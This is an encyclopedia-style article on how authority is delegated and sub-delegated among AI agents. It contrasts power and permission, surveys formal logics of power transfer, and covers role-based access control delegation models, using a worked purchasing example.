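# Delegation and Sub-delegation of Authority Among Artificial Agents

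## Powers, permissions and the act of delegating

Delegation is the act by which one agent gives another the authority to do something on its behalf or in its place. Companies, governments and computer systems all depend on it. In computer systems, a database administrator lets a colleague read a table, a user lets a calendar program send invitations, and an AI agent starts a second AI agent (a subagent) and gives it part of a job. Sub-delegation occurs when the receiver passes on the authority it received. A series of these steps forms a delegation chain, which starts from a source of authority, meaning a person or body whose authority over the matter the others accept without a grant from anyone else in the system.

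Legal theorists described these relations first. Logicians began to formalise them in the 1960s, and security engineers built their own versions into access control, the part of a computer system that decides who may read, change or run what. This older work is harder to apply to AI agents. Traditional automated systems choose from a fixed set of actions, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out, whereas an AI agent interprets loose instructions in ordinary language. Its users therefore give it considerable discretion over how to do the job, often without settling what it may do along the way.

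An agent's authority consists of the powers and permissions that an institution or computer system recognises it as having. Powers and permissions differ, and much of the trouble with delegation comes from confusing them.

### Able, allowed and empowered

The word "can" has three meanings when applied to an agent. It can mean that the agent is practically able to do an act. It can also mean that the agent has permission, so the act breaks no rule, or that the agent has a power, so the act changes what somebody may, must or can validly do.

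Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot drew this three-way distinction in the 1990s using an example from the logician David Makinson. Artikis and Sergot repeat the example in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. A priest is told not to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up their children in the priest's faith. The priest marries a couple who have promised nothing. The church may punish the priest, but the marriage is valid. Jones and Sergot added that a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power to marry people.

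A priest who is ill in bed and under orders not to marry a couple still has the power to marry them, but has neither the ability nor the permission. A seminarian may have only permission if the bishop has given him leave to perform a wedding on Saturday, but he has lost his voice and his ordination has slipped to the following week. An actor who knows every word of the service, but whom the church has forbidden to perform it, has only the ability to say the words, and saying them would not create a marriage.

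The consequences of a breach depend on whether the agent lacked permission or power. Following Makinson, Markovich (2019) notes in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* that someone who acts without permission has to expect a sanction, while someone who acts without the power has not performed the act at all. If an agent with the power to grant access uses it against orders, the access exists and somebody has to withdraw it, whereas an agent without that power creates no access to withdraw.

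Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich observe in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computer systems generally equate permission to do something on the system with the power to do it, citing the command that grants privileges in the MySQL database and the "allow" lines in the settings of the Apache web server. Equating the two is harmless as long as the software blocks every forbidden act in advance. It causes problems when the rules forbid acts that the software does not block, as in a digital market where a fraudulent scheme uses transactions that the infrastructure lets through and people recognise the fraud only afterwards. An AI agent that holds a working password but has been instructed not to use it is in much the same position as Makinson's priest.

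The opposite case, permission without power, is more ordinary. A rule may permit smoking, another of their examples, but smoking involves no power because it changes nobody's rights.

Designers can keep the layers separate in software. Artikis and Sergot specify a version of NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital information online, on four levels: what each participant is physically able to do, what powers it has, what it may or must do, and what sanctions follow a breach. A buyer is able to send a payment order only if its bank balance plus its overdraft covers the amount. A separate rule determines whether it is permitted to pay. They also note that a permission belongs to a particular rulebook. The protocol may let a merchant program quote any price, while the program's own designers forbid it to quote below cost.

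### Power, liability and counts-as rules

The standard definition of a legal power comes from the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who in 1913 separated the several meanings of "right" into more exact concepts. Sergot's *Normative Positions* presents these concepts in two groups of four. One group, which includes claims and duties, describes relations between people at a given moment. The other, which includes power, describes how those relations change.

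Hohfeld paired every power with a liability. If one party has the power to change another's legal position, the other party has a liability, which means only that its position is open to change, not that it owes damages. In Hohfeld's example, A mails B an offer to sell a plot of land for ten thousand dollars. Once the letter arrives, B has the power to bind them both by posting an acceptance, and A has a liability that lasts until the offer lapses or A revokes it.

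Appointing an agent works in the same way, except that the appointment creates another power. The principal (the person for whom an agent acts) might give the agent the power to sell the principal's goods or to sign contracts that the principal must honour. From then on the principal has a liability towards the agent, because the agent's acts can put the principal in debt.

Markovich argues that a power is always a power over somebody, contrary to the everyday habit of saying that someone simply "has the power" to do a thing. A US state can summon its citizens to jury service, but not those with an exemption, and it cannot summon Markovich, who is Hungarian. Similarly, "this agent can delegate" leaves out whose resources the agent can open to others and who has to accept the result.

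A signature or a few spoken words can change relations between people. Jones and Sergot's explanation, in Sergot's summary, is that this power rests on a counts-as rule. Within a given institution, a certain kind of act, by a certain agent in certain circumstances, counts as an act that creates or alters such relations. Sileno and colleagues mention a department in which a secretary's signature counts as the employer's. A visitor's signature would not have that effect. Programs contain such rules too, though programmers seldom call them that. For example, a server applies one when it treats any message with a valid digital signature as an order from the owner of the signing key.

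Markovich warns against merging the philosopher John Searle's counts-as notion of power with Hohfeld's. The counts-as notion explains how a registrar's words create a marriage that everyone recognises. Hohfeld's notion takes legal institutions as given and describes who can change whose legal position. Formal models of power draw on one or the other, but an account of delegation needs both. The counts-as rule determines whether a message from one program to another is a grant at all, and the pairing of power and liability identifies the party whose legal position can be changed under that grant.

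### What delegation hands over

Definitions of delegation for AI agents differ on what is transferred. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where delegation means the transfer of duties, but then concentrates on access to resources, arguing that limits on access are easier to enforce than limits on everything an agent might do. That is a sensible engineering choice, but a duty to do something differs from access to the means of doing it. The word "delegation" is used for the transfer of at least four things: a task, a permission, a power and responsibility.

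An agent can receive a task without the permissions needed to do it. An assistant told to buy paper, for example, may have no account to buy it with. With AI agents, the more common fault is that the system infers permission from the task itself. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user who types "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, not a set of limits that a machine could check. The model works out a series of operations for itself. The paper calls the missing set of limits an "authorization envelope", a record of the operations, objects, recipients and time window that the task allows, and of how far the agent may delegate further. Delegation is explicit when it produces such a concrete record, and implicit when the system infers authority from an instruction or from the session in which the user typed it.

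A permission lets the delegate act without breaking a rule, while a power lets it change someone's rights or duties, for instance by giving a permission to a third agent. People in ordinary offices often have one without the other. A clerk, for example, may have permission to enter the archive but no power to admit anyone else.

The sources differ most on responsibility. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) assigns it to ownership, which ties an agent to the human who answers for it, and not to delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. For example, if Alice lets an agent she owns trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times, the right to trade expires at the second time, but Alice is still the owner. *Intelligent AI Delegation* instead counts responsibility among the things that delegation transfers. The two views are compatible if a delegate can become answerable to its delegator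 while the delegator stays answerable to everyone else, as in most employment. Whether software can be answerable to anyone is a harder question that a definition cannot settle.

### Copies, transfers and proxies

A delegator usually keeps a permission or power after granting it to a delegate. The University of Surrey's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025), for example, states that the university's Council and Senate retain the power to exercise the functions they have delegated.

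In a transfer, the delegator loses what it gives. Someone who hands over the only key to a room has made a transfer, and so has an official who can no longer decide a case after assigning it to a colleague. Research on role-based access control, which attaches permissions to jobs rather than individuals, long focused on grants, where the delegator keeps the permission. This was largely because transfers are harder to enforce, since the system must remove a permission from one user at the moment it gives it to another.

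A proxy acts on the delegator's authority and receives none of its own, and its acts count as the delegator's. A secretary who signs for an employer is a proxy, so if the employer loses the authority to sign, the secretary's signature immediately becomes invalid. Surrey's scheme similarly lets whoever approves a contract delegate the physical signature while keeping the decision.

An AI agent that logs in with its user's password is a proxy in this sense, whether or not anyone intended it to be. The service treats the agent as the user, applies the user's permissions and logs the agent's actions under the user's name. Nothing in the exchange specifies which part of the user's authority the agent was supposed to have.

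### A purchasing case

Suppose Mara, a manager, lets an AI purchasing agent, P, place orders for the company up to €5,000 in total and delegate that permission. P grants the permission to two other agents, Q and R, and Q grants it to a fourth agent, S. A second manager, Leo, has independently granted S the same permission.

The case can be drawn as a graph with six points and five arrows. The arrows run from Mara to P, from P to Q and R, from Q to S, and from Leo to S. No arrow points to Mara or Leo, because they are the sources of authority. S is at the end of two delegation chains, a long one from Mara through P and Q and a short one directly from Leo.

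Mara has given P permission to order and the power to create the same permission in other agents. Strictly, the permission to order includes a power, since an order leaves the company owing money, but access-control systems would record the two together as a permission. The scope of a grant is the range of acts, resources, amounts and times that it covers. *Overlaying Governance* lists restrictions that a delegator can add, including an expiry date, a condition such as a region, a maximum length for the chain and a requirement that several people approve. Mara set only an amount. P must have granted copies of its permission, because transferring the whole permission to Q would have left P with nothing to give R.

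S received a permission through Q only if Q had the power to grant it. Mara gave P a power to delegate, but it does not follow that P passed this power to Q along with the permission to order, or that P could have. If Q had the power but was instructed not to use it, S holds a valid permission and Q is at fault for granting it.

Mara's spending limit was €5,000 in total, but if the ordering system keeps a separate count for each agent, P, Q, R and S could together spend €20,000 under her grant without any of them passing its own limit. It is also unclear so far whether Leo's €5,000 is in addition to Mara's or comes out of the same budget.

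Finally, P may withdraw the grant to Q. The revocation scheme, the rule that fixes which other grants survive a withdrawal, determines what S keeps. S might lose everything, keep everything, or lose what came through Q and keep what came from Leo. If S keeps Leo's grant, it can still place the same orders, and P may have no record explaining why.

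## How a logic represents a power that changes hands

In the purchasing case, S has a valid permission through Q only if P's grant gave Q a power as well as a permission. A logic can be used to calculate whether it did only if it can describe the situation before the grant, the grant itself and the situation after it. Logicians have represented a power as a rule about whose act counts, as a licence to edit a list of norms, as an operation on a ranking of possible situations, and as control over a variable. They were not all modelling the same thing, and a failure of delegation that is easy to describe in one model may be impossible to describe in another.

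### A rule and a goal

The usual counts-as rule leads directly from a physical fact to an institutional one. Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre objected in *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006) that someone acting on the institution's behalf often has to recognise the physical fact first.

Their example is a town that bans cars without catalytic converters from its streets when the air is bad. The town could count any car with a converter as a catalytic car. More realistically, an official inspects the car and records the result, and the car gets its legal status from the record. A driver who has fitted a converter but has no record of it is still subject to the ban.

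Let x be the physical fact that the car has a converter, a the official's act of recording one, and p the institutional fact that the car is catalytic. The simple rule leads from x to p. Boella and van der Torre replace it with two components:

- The official's act a counts as making p true.
- The institution has the goal that p should be true whenever x is.

The second component makes sense because they model the institution as an agent with beliefs and goals, purely as a technical device. They call the combination of the two components a delegation of power.

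Since the counts-as rule does not mention x, the official's act may not match the facts. If the car has a converter and the official does nothing, the official neglects the power and the car lacks the status it should have. If the official records a converter that does not exist, perhaps for a bribe, the official abuses the power. The car is then legally catalytic until somebody with the power to cancel the record does so.

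Boella and van der Torre distinguish this from two simpler relations. In institutional empowerment, an agent's act counts as an act of the institution, but the institution does not have the goal that the agent perform it. In the delegation of a goal, an agent receives a goal but no power to achieve it. If Mara gives P both the power to order and the goal of keeping the office supplied, P neglects the power if it lets the paper run out and abuses it if it orders goods that nobody needs. The supplier can still demand payment for those goods. If P has the power without the goal, it does not fail by ordering nothing.

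Some powers are meant to work without such a goal. *Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (Dong, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) describes a municipality that hires a contractor to renovate a park and then pays late. In the first version of the contract, late payment automatically gives the contractor a claim to compensation. In another version, the contractor has only a power to recognise the breach, and no claim exists until the contractor uses it. The contractor may also wait, or agree with the municipality on a later deadline, which removes the power to recognise the original breach. The contractor holds the power for its own benefit, so waiting is not neglect. A system that delegates powers to software therefore has to record whether the delegate is supposed to use them, and for what, before anyone can classify the delegate's inaction.

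The 2006 definition describes a single step between an institution and someone who acts for it. For an official to appoint a deputy, a further rule must make the appointment count as creating a new counts-as rule for the deputy's acts. The definition does not settle when such a further rule exists. General results about these delegations are also hard to prove. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, call the framework rich and compelling but note that it has no overarching formal language and few technical results.

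### Editing a list of norms

Oren, Luck and Miles, in *A Model of Normative Power* (2010), start from the norms that are in force at a given moment, such as obligations and permissions. A normative power is the power to create, delete or modify them. They write it as a tuple, an ordered list, with four places:

⟨mandators, context, norms removed, norms added⟩

The mandators are the agents who can use the power, and the context is the condition under which they can use it. Using the power deletes the norms in the third place and creates those in the fourth. P's power to grant permission to order then looks like this:

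⟨{P}, Mara's grant to P is in force, ∅, {x may order up to €n, where n ≤ 5,000}⟩

The symbol ∅ means that the grant removes nothing, so P keeps its permission and the delegate receives a copy. A designer would turn the grant into a transfer by putting P's permission in the third place. The same act would then delete P's permission and create the delegate's.

The fourth place contains a template with blanks for the delegate and the amount. Without templates, Mara would need to write a separate power for each agent P might choose and each sum P might allow. Deciding which norms fit a template is difficult. Logical entailment, the obvious test, accepts too many norms.

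Suppose P also has the power to impose duties on Q that fit the template "Q must report each order". P imposes the duty "Q must report each order and pay P's computing bill". Doing both includes reporting each order, so the new duty entails the duty in the template and passes the test. P has then used a power over reporting to make Q pay a bill. The same problem arises with permissions, since a permission to order paper and sign leases entails a permission to order paper. If the test is reversed, so that the template's duty must entail the new one, P could impose the duty "Q must report each order or pay the bill", which Q can satisfy without reporting anything. It is safer to check the form of the norm and accept only what results from filling the template's blanks within their limits.

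Oren and colleagues then extend the model to powers that modify other powers, which is what sub-delegation requires. Mara can let P make Q a delegator by giving P a power whose fourth place contains another power:

⟨{P}, Mara's grant to P is in force, ∅, {⟨{Q}, P's grant to Q is in force, ∅, {x may order up to €n, where n ≤ 5,000}⟩}⟩

If P has only the simpler power, it can give Q permission to order, but Q's attempt to give S the same permission has no effect. If P has the nested power, it can give Q the power to grant S a permission. S still cannot grant one to anyone else, because the innermost bracket contains only a permission. Each additional level of delegation needs another layer of brackets. To allow a chain of unlimited length, a designer must explicitly define a power that can create copies of itself.

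The tuple determines whether a grant takes effect, and a separate norm determines whether P is permitted to make it. The model can therefore represent a delegate who makes a valid grant against orders. It handles limits less well, because the condition n ≤ 5,000 applies to each grant separately. The €20,000 problem in the purchasing case returns unless the context also refers to the agents' combined spending.

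A plain set of norms also does not record where a norm came from. S receives the same permission from Q and from Leo, but the set stores it only once, so deleting the permission Q granted would also delete the one Leo granted. A designer can prevent this by labelling each permission with the grant that created it.

### Changing what the law ranks highest

An older tradition in logic defined power through permission. Under the philosopher Lars Lindahl's definition, j has the power to put i under a duty if j is permitted to see to it that i has that duty. This definition rules out Makinson's priest, who has the power to marry the couple but lacks permission to do so.

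Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, avoid this by treating the use of a power as an update, an operation that turns one model of the legal situation into another. They adapted the method from dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how people's knowledge changes when they learn something.

The model of a situation consists of possible states, with a separate ranking of those states for each pair of parties. The ranking for a driver and a city, for example, puts one state above another if it better fulfills the driver's obligations to the city. In a finite model, the driver's obligations to the city are whatever is true in all of the highest-ranked states. A legal act has a precondition, which determines the states in which an agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which determines the facts it changes. The acts are also ranked. The update pairs each old state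 with each act that is possible in it. It ranks these state-act pairs by their acts, and uses the old ranking of the states when the acts tie.

Dong and Roy illustrate this with a car parked without a permit on display. The driver has broken a rule, but she owes no fine until a parking officer confirms the violation and issues a ticket. The officer can issue the ticket only if the car is parked without a permit. After the update, the city has a claim against the driver for the fine. The officer's superior at the town hall can cancel the ticket, and this second update produces a model with the same structure as the original. Markovich's earlier analysis could not represent the cancellation, because she modelled the use of a power as a public announcement, which deletes states permanently.

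By a natural first definition, an agent has a power over a legal position if one of its acts would result in that position. This gives the officer a power over every existing duty that the ticket leaves unchanged, so Dong and Roy add a second definition that requires a change. An agent has the power to establish a position that does not hold now if one of its available acts would make it hold, and the power to cancel a position that holds now if one of its acts would end it. If no available act of the agent would change the position, the parties have an immunity against that agent, which is Hohfeld's term for the absence of a liability.

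The main case comes from German contract law. A homeowner asks an agent to buy supplies and tells the agent to spend no more than €500, but the agent buys €600 worth of goods from a shop. German law treats the power to represent someone as separate from the private agreement behind it, so the sale is valid, and the homeowner owns the goods and owes the shop €600. The rule protects shops, which usually cannot know what the homeowner told the agent. It does not protect a shop that colluded with the agent or should have known about the limit.

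In the model, the purchase reverses the ranking, moving the states in which the homeowner pays the €600 from the bottom to the top. This reversal represents the agent's legal ability. To represent permissibility, Dong and Roy add a marker for violations and call an act permitted if the agent can perform it without making the marker true. The purchase makes the marker true, so the same act creates a binding debt and breaches the agent's instructions.

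Programmers can get the same separation in eFLINT, a working language for writing legal and organisational rules that a computer can check. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes support for both institutional power and permission as an explicit design goal of eFLINT.

Dong and Roy's approach requires the modeller to supply much of the legal reasoning. The modeller attaches the violation marker to the purchase by hand, because the logic does not derive the violation from the €500 limit. The logic also has a side effect, which they acknowledge. Once the officer has issued the ticket, the city has a claim to the fine and, absurdly, a claim that the driver should park without a permit. They trace this to their theory of conditional duties, which a user could replace while keeping the updates. They give a complete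 set of axioms for the logic and show that every formula about the effect of an act is equivalent to a formula about the situation before it, but they concede that the resulting formulas are too complex to reveal much about how powers relate to duties.

Delegation fits into this framework indirectly. Dong and Roy allow the position that a power changes to be another power, so a formula can express that P's act would give Q the power to bind the company. But an update changes only facts and rankings, and the modeller supplies the acts. To represent P's grant, the modeller has to give Q in advance an ordering act with the precondition "Q is authorised", and give P an act that makes this precondition true. This works for Q, R and S because the case names them, but it works less well for an AI agent that starts subagents nobody has listed.

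The order of the updates is also the only representation of time, which is not enough to express a permission that expires on Friday. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines duties with step-by-step time and an operator for "the agent sees to it that", so a formula can describe both a duty that persists and a power to change it. A computer can in principle decide whether any given formula of the logic is valid.

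### Handing over a variable

DCL-PC, a logic by van der Hoek and colleagues, represents a system as a list of true-or-false variables and assigns each variable to exactly one agent. It leaves out norms and defines an agent's power as the ability to set its own variables, which in computing terms is write access.

A formula ◇_C φ means that the agents in group C can set their variables so as to make φ true while everything else remains the same. Delegation is a small program:

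i ⇝ₚ j

In the program i ⇝ₚ j, agent i gives agent j control of variable p. Agent i can run the program only if it controls p. Afterwards j controls p and i does not, but the value of p does not change. Larger programs join such steps in sequence, choose between them, repeat them or make them depend on a test. The formula ⟨i ⇝ₚ j⟩φ means that i can give j control of p and that φ is true afterwards.

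In one example from van der Hoek and colleagues, agent 1 controls p and q, and agent 2 controls r. If agent 1 gives agent 2 either p or q, agent 2 can make "p or q, and also r" true on its own. Another example has a server and two clients. The server must be able to prevent two variables from being true together, and the clients must be able to make at least one of them true. The server holds one of the variables and exchanges it for the other from time to time. Van der Hoek and colleagues express in a formula that both abilities survive any number of these exchanges. A system designer would want this kind of guarantee before letting agents reassign control among themselves.

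The two standard computational problems for such a logic are model checking, which means deciding whether a formula is true in a given situation, and satisfiability, which means deciding whether any situation makes it true. Both are PSPACE-complete for DCL-PC. A computer can solve them with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though possibly not in a reasonable time, and they are as hard as any problem with that property. Both are also PSPACE-complete for CL-PC, the earlier logic in which nobody can transfer anything, so adding delegation does not move them into a harder class. This was not obvious, because satisfiability in standard dynamic logic, the source of the program operators, is complete for the larger class EXPTIME.

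The explanation is that a transfer can change only a small number of things. With n agents and k variables, there are nᵏ ways to distribute control and 2ᵏ ways to set the values. Four agents and eight variables give 65,536 distributions and 256 settings, or 16,777,216 situations in all. Although this number is large, each situation takes little space to write down, and a program can examine them one at a time without storing the earlier ones. Repeating transfers forever also adds nothing new, because the system eventually returns to an earlier distribution.

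The simplicity that makes these results possible also makes DCL-PC a poor fit for the purchasing case. Every delegation is a transfer, so if P hands the variable "an order goes out" to Q, P can no longer give it to R, and S cannot hold it from both Q and Leo. A state of the system shows who controls a variable but not how they came to control it, so the delegation chain is lost as soon as P, Q and S have carried out the steps. The logic also has no notion of permission. An agent that can set a variable cannot be at fault for doing so, so the logic cannot represent Makinson's priest or the agent who overspends at the shop.

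Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024) keeps the idea that agents control facts but adds claims, duties and legal powers as separate parts of the model. It uses one kind of action to change facts and another to change legal relations, and it supplies a sound and complete calculus. *I Would If I Could* (2026) presents two logics in which updates change the actions available to agents. In the simpler one, ATL-D, checking a formula takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a suitable update of limited size exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The other, ATEL-D, also tracks knowledge. An agent that receives an action under some condition learns that the condition was true, even if it already had the action. A conditional grant can therefore leak information to a delegate without increasing its authority.

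### Passing on the power to delegate

In DCL-PC, an agent can set a variable if and only if it can give the variable away. Van der Hoek and colleagues derive this equivalence and then object to it, because people often let someone make a choice for them without wanting that person to pass it on. In the original version of the logic, if Mara appoints P to place orders, she also enables P to appoint Q, and Q to appoint S.

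They propose a repair with two lists, one of who can set each variable and another of who can reassign it. P can then order without being able to delegate. The agent with the right to reassign a variable can take it from whoever has it and give it to anyone, so Mara could move the ordering variable from P to Q without asking P. But transfers change only the first list. The right to reassign is fixed from the start, so Mara can never let P choose who places orders next.

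Another proposal is a hierarchy in which an agent at level 1 can set the variable, an agent at level 2 can reassign level 1, an agent at level 3 can reassign level 2, and so on up to some highest level. Mara could then pass the right to reassign to P if she holds the level above that right. The designer has to choose the number of levels in advance, and nobody inside the system can pass on the highest one. Van der Hoek and colleagues offer both proposals as directions for research and give no results about either.

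Oren and colleagues' nested powers give Mara the finest control. She can let P order, let P appoint others to order, or let P appoint others who can appoint people themselves, and each choice corresponds to a different tuple. Sadighi Firozabadi and Sergot's calculus of authority certificates also lets an agent receive the power to create a permission separately from the permission itself. Dong and Roy's logic can state that one agent has a power over another agent's power, but only for acts the modeller has already supplied. Boella and van der Torre's definition needs an extra counts-as rule for every official who may appoint a deputy. Norman and Reed's logic of delegation is less useful here because it concerns passing on responsibility, not control.

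A shared password works much like a variable in the original DCL-PC, except that the giver keeps a copy. Whoever can use it can also pass it on, whatever its owner intended. If Mara gives P a password, she can tell P not to share it and blame P if P does, but she cannot let P use it without also making P able to share it.

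## Delegating through roles in an organisation

Mara gave P permission to order, but the company would not want orders to depend on her. If she leaves, her successor should be able to place orders from their first day, and Mara should no longer be able to. Organisations usually arrange this by attaching authority to a role, such as office manager, and deciding separately who holds the role.

### Why authority goes with the job

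A company can owe money and break contracts, but it cannot sign anything itself. *Roles, Counts-as and Deontic and Action Logics* (2006) points out that someone has to act on its behalf, and that outsiders have to know who that is. A statute names posts rather than individuals so that it doesn't need amending whenever someone leaves. An election or appointment decides who fills each post.

Roles also separate the capacities in which one person acts. *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency* (Carmo, 2007) gives the example of a company administrator who may drive a company car on duty but perhaps not on holiday. Even if the company allows holiday driving, it will probably pay for an accident only if the administrator was on duty.

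In computer systems, roles are attractive mainly because they save administrators work. Dresdner Bank's role system had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. When people in a job needed access to a new program, an administrator could add one permission to one role instead of editing each person's record.

Carmo warns against treating a role as a kind of agent, since only its holders act. A role is also not the set of its holders, because the same person may be the only president of two companies, though the two presidencies are different roles. It is also not a list of duties and permissions, since the company can change the list and keep the role.

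Holders can also depart from what the role requires. In *Autonomy in an Organizational Context* (Pacheco, 2004), an organisation describes the behaviour it expects from each role and sets sanctions for deviations, but does not try to make deviations impossible. A logic for such an organisation has to represent both what a holder did and what the role required.

### Acting in a role

José Carmo and Olga Pacheco developed a logic that labels each act with the role in which someone performed it. Its central formula is:

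E(a:r) φ

The formula means that agent a, acting in role r, brings it about that φ. It does not specify how a does this, and it is true only if φ has actually come about.

One of the roles Carmo describes is the owner of a building, who is the only person who can sell it. Suppose Ana owns a warehouse and is also president of a company that rents space there. If she signs a document selling the warehouse, the sale is valid if she signs as owner but void if she signs as president, because the company does not own the warehouse.

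In the first case, E(Ana:owner) sold is true. In the second, E(Ana:president) signed is true, but no counts-as rule leads from the president's signature to a sale, so nobody has sold anything and E(Ana:president) sold is false. The administrator's holiday drive, by contrast, breaks a rule but still happens.

Someone still has to work out Ana's role from what she physically did. Carmo gives several possible counts-as rules for this: a notary who signs legal documents always acts as a notary, a president's official acts inside the company's building count as the president's, and someone who shows the ownership document before signing acts as the owner. A looser rule counts an act as performed in every role the agent holds. The agent then doesn't have to declare a role, but a mistake made in one job can take effect through authority meant for another.

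In role-based access control, a user activates some roles at the start of a session, and the system allows only what those roles allow. If an AI agent works in a session where all of its user's roles are active, the agent can do anything those roles allow.

Once Ana sells the warehouse, she no longer holds the role of owner. Carmo suggests checking her role immediately before the act, but the logic cannot refer to two moments. That would require operators from dynamic logic, which van der Hoek and colleagues used for transfers of control.

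### From the role to its holder

The logic defines a role's duties through the people who hold it. With O for "it is obligatory that", the definition is:

O(r) φ = for every agent x, if x holds r, then O E(x:r) φ

A new treasurer therefore has the treasurer's duties on taking office, without a separate grant. The treasurer must perform these duties as treasurer, so one who pays the company's tax bill as a private individual has not fulfilled the duty to pay it. Carmo defines a role's permissions and prohibitions in the same way.

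A role's power to represent the organisation needs a counts-as rule. For an organisation o and a normative system s, such as national law, the rule is:

for every agent x: E(x:r) φ ⇒ₛ E(o:o) φ

Anything a holder of role r brings about in that role, within the scope of the representation, counts in s as something the organisation brought about acting as itself.

The company can now pass duties to its role-holders, and their acts can create duties for the company. The company owes tax, and its statute makes payment the treasurer's duty. The treasurer signs a loan to cover the bill, which gives the company a new duty to repay the bank. The statute must assign that duty to somebody too. Carmo requires this so that it is clear who may be punished if the company fails to repay.

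Suppose the treasurer wants a clerk to file the tax return. If the statute lets the treasurer assign duties to junior posts, the treasurer can just instruct the clerk. If the clerk works in a department outside the treasurer's control, the two can make a contract, which the logic represents as a joint act that creates duties for both. The treasurer may also be able to make the clerk a representative, so that the clerk's filing counts as the treasurer's.

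Pacheco (2001), in *Especificação Normativa de Agentes Institucionais e da Interacção entre Agentes*, models the logic on the legal relationships of mandate and representation. A mandate obliges someone to act for another person. A delegator often needs one as well as representation, because representation alone does not create a duty to act. For example, a clerk's duty to file comes from an instruction or a contract.

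In standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, a duty to do something is also a duty to do everything that logically follows from it. If the treasurer makes the clerk file, it follows that the clerk files. The treasurer's duty to make the clerk file would therefore give the clerk a duty to file, even if the clerk worked for another firm and had never heard of the treasurer. Carmo avoids this by giving up the general rule, so the clerk's duty has to come from another source, such as an instruction from someone with the power to give it.

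### Who may delegate which role

Role-based access control has fewer concepts. Users hold roles, roles have permissions, and the system refuses any act that the user's active roles do not cover. The model has no concept of duty, so it cannot represent a delegate who neglects the job.

Early versions also required a security officer to assign every role. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2003) describes why this was impractical for a police department. Police officers on different projects needed to share information around the clock, and a security officer would have had to take part in every handover.

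In *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (2000), Barka and Sandhu proposed letting users delegate their own roles. Administrators write a list, called can-delegate, of pairs of roles. An original member of a role is someone an administrator put in it. If the pair (a, b) is on the list, any original member of role a can make any original member of role b also a member of a. In their example of a university department, professors can delegate their role to secretaries and teaching assistants but not to students. The delegator sets a time limit, and a delegated member cannot delegate the role further.

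RDM2000, the model from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the pairs with triples:

can_delegate(r, c, n)

Here r is a role, c is a condition on the roles that the recipient already holds, and n is the maximum number of delegation steps. The condition can combine roles with "and", "or" and "not". A member of r, or of any role senior to r, can delegate r or any role junior to r. For example, if a triple lets the lead of project 1 delegate to officers on project 2, the director, who ranks above the lead, can make one of those officers a collaborator on project 1.

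Both models become more complicated with role hierarchies, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. Barka and Sandhu call delegation from a junior to a senior role useless because the senior already has every permission the junior could give, but this is true only if senior roles inherit all of those permissions. For example, a hospital director may have no access to patient records until a doctor grants it.

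A system can also work out who may delegate what from the role hierarchy, so administrators don't have to maintain a long list. One method uses a role's administrative scope. A junior role is within a senior role's scope if every role above the junior one is either the senior role or a role above or below the senior role. The scope of the project 1 lead includes the project's officers and reporters, but not the general role of police officer, because the roles of project 2 are also above that role.

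### When a whole role is too much

Suppose Mara's role as office manager lets her place orders, approve staff leave, read salary files and change suppliers' bank details. P only needs to place orders. In Barka and Sandhu's basic model, Mara must delegate the whole role or nothing, so P receives all four permissions. If a forged email then persuades P to change a supplier's bank details, the change will go through, even though P's job never required that permission.

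One of Barka and Sandhu's extensions addresses this by having an administrator divide each role's permissions into delegable and non-delegable ones. Delegates receive only the delegable ones. If ordering is the only delegable permission, P gets exactly what it needs. But the division is the same for every delegate. If Mara also wants an assistant to approve leave while she is away, the administrator has to make that permission delegable too, and then P can also approve leave and the assistant can also place orders.

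RDM2000 allows partial delegation through junior roles. If the company has a buyer role below office manager, with only the permission to order, Mara can delegate that role to P without delegating her other permissions. This works well when an administrator has already created a role that fits the task, but badly for an AI agent whose tasks change from hour to hour, because each new combination of permissions needs a new role.

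Zhang, Oh and Sandhu (2003) argue in *PBDM* that users often want to delegate only part of a role, and they propose a model based on permissions. Mara could then delegate the permission to order without waiting for a suitable role. Her €5,000 limit would still need a separate check.

### Keeping the role or giving it up

*Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, a second paper by Barka and Sandhu from 2000, calls grants monotonic and transfers non-monotonic. A delegator who makes a temporary transfer can end it at any time and get the role back. After a permanent transfer, only the security officer can restore the role.

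They choose grants for temporary delegation. A professor who keeps the role can correct a delegate's mistakes and take over if the delegate suddenly leaves. The argument is weaker for a role that should have only one holder. If a company's president grants the role to a deputy during a holiday instead of transferring it, two people can bind the company, and they may sign contracts that conflict.

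Role hierarchies complicate transfers. Suppose the lead of project 1 transfers the junior role of project officer to a colleague. The lead still has that role's permissions, because the lead role inherits them. The system can suspend the lead role, which removes more permissions than the lead transferred, or it can block the transferred permissions within the lead role, which requires a list of exceptions for each person.

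Delegates may also need protection from unwanted grants. Barka and Sandhu mention systems in which every user has a storage quota. If delegation does not require the recipient's agreement, one user can use up another's quota by creating large files and delegating them to that user.

### How many steps

Role-based models have to set some limit on how many times a role can be delegated onward. Barka and Sandhu's basic model allows one step, so a delegate cannot delegate again. Their extension to two steps adds a separate class of members for the second step. Their *Framework* leaves out longer chains of temporary delegation because of the complications.

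RDM2000 limits delegation by counting the steps from an original member of the role. An original member has depth 0, each delegation adds 1, and users can delegate only if their depth is below the maximum, n. If Mara's role has a maximum of 2, P is at depth 1 and can delegate to Q and R, who are at depth 2 and cannot delegate further. Q's grant to S therefore fails, so S can order only under Leo's grant.

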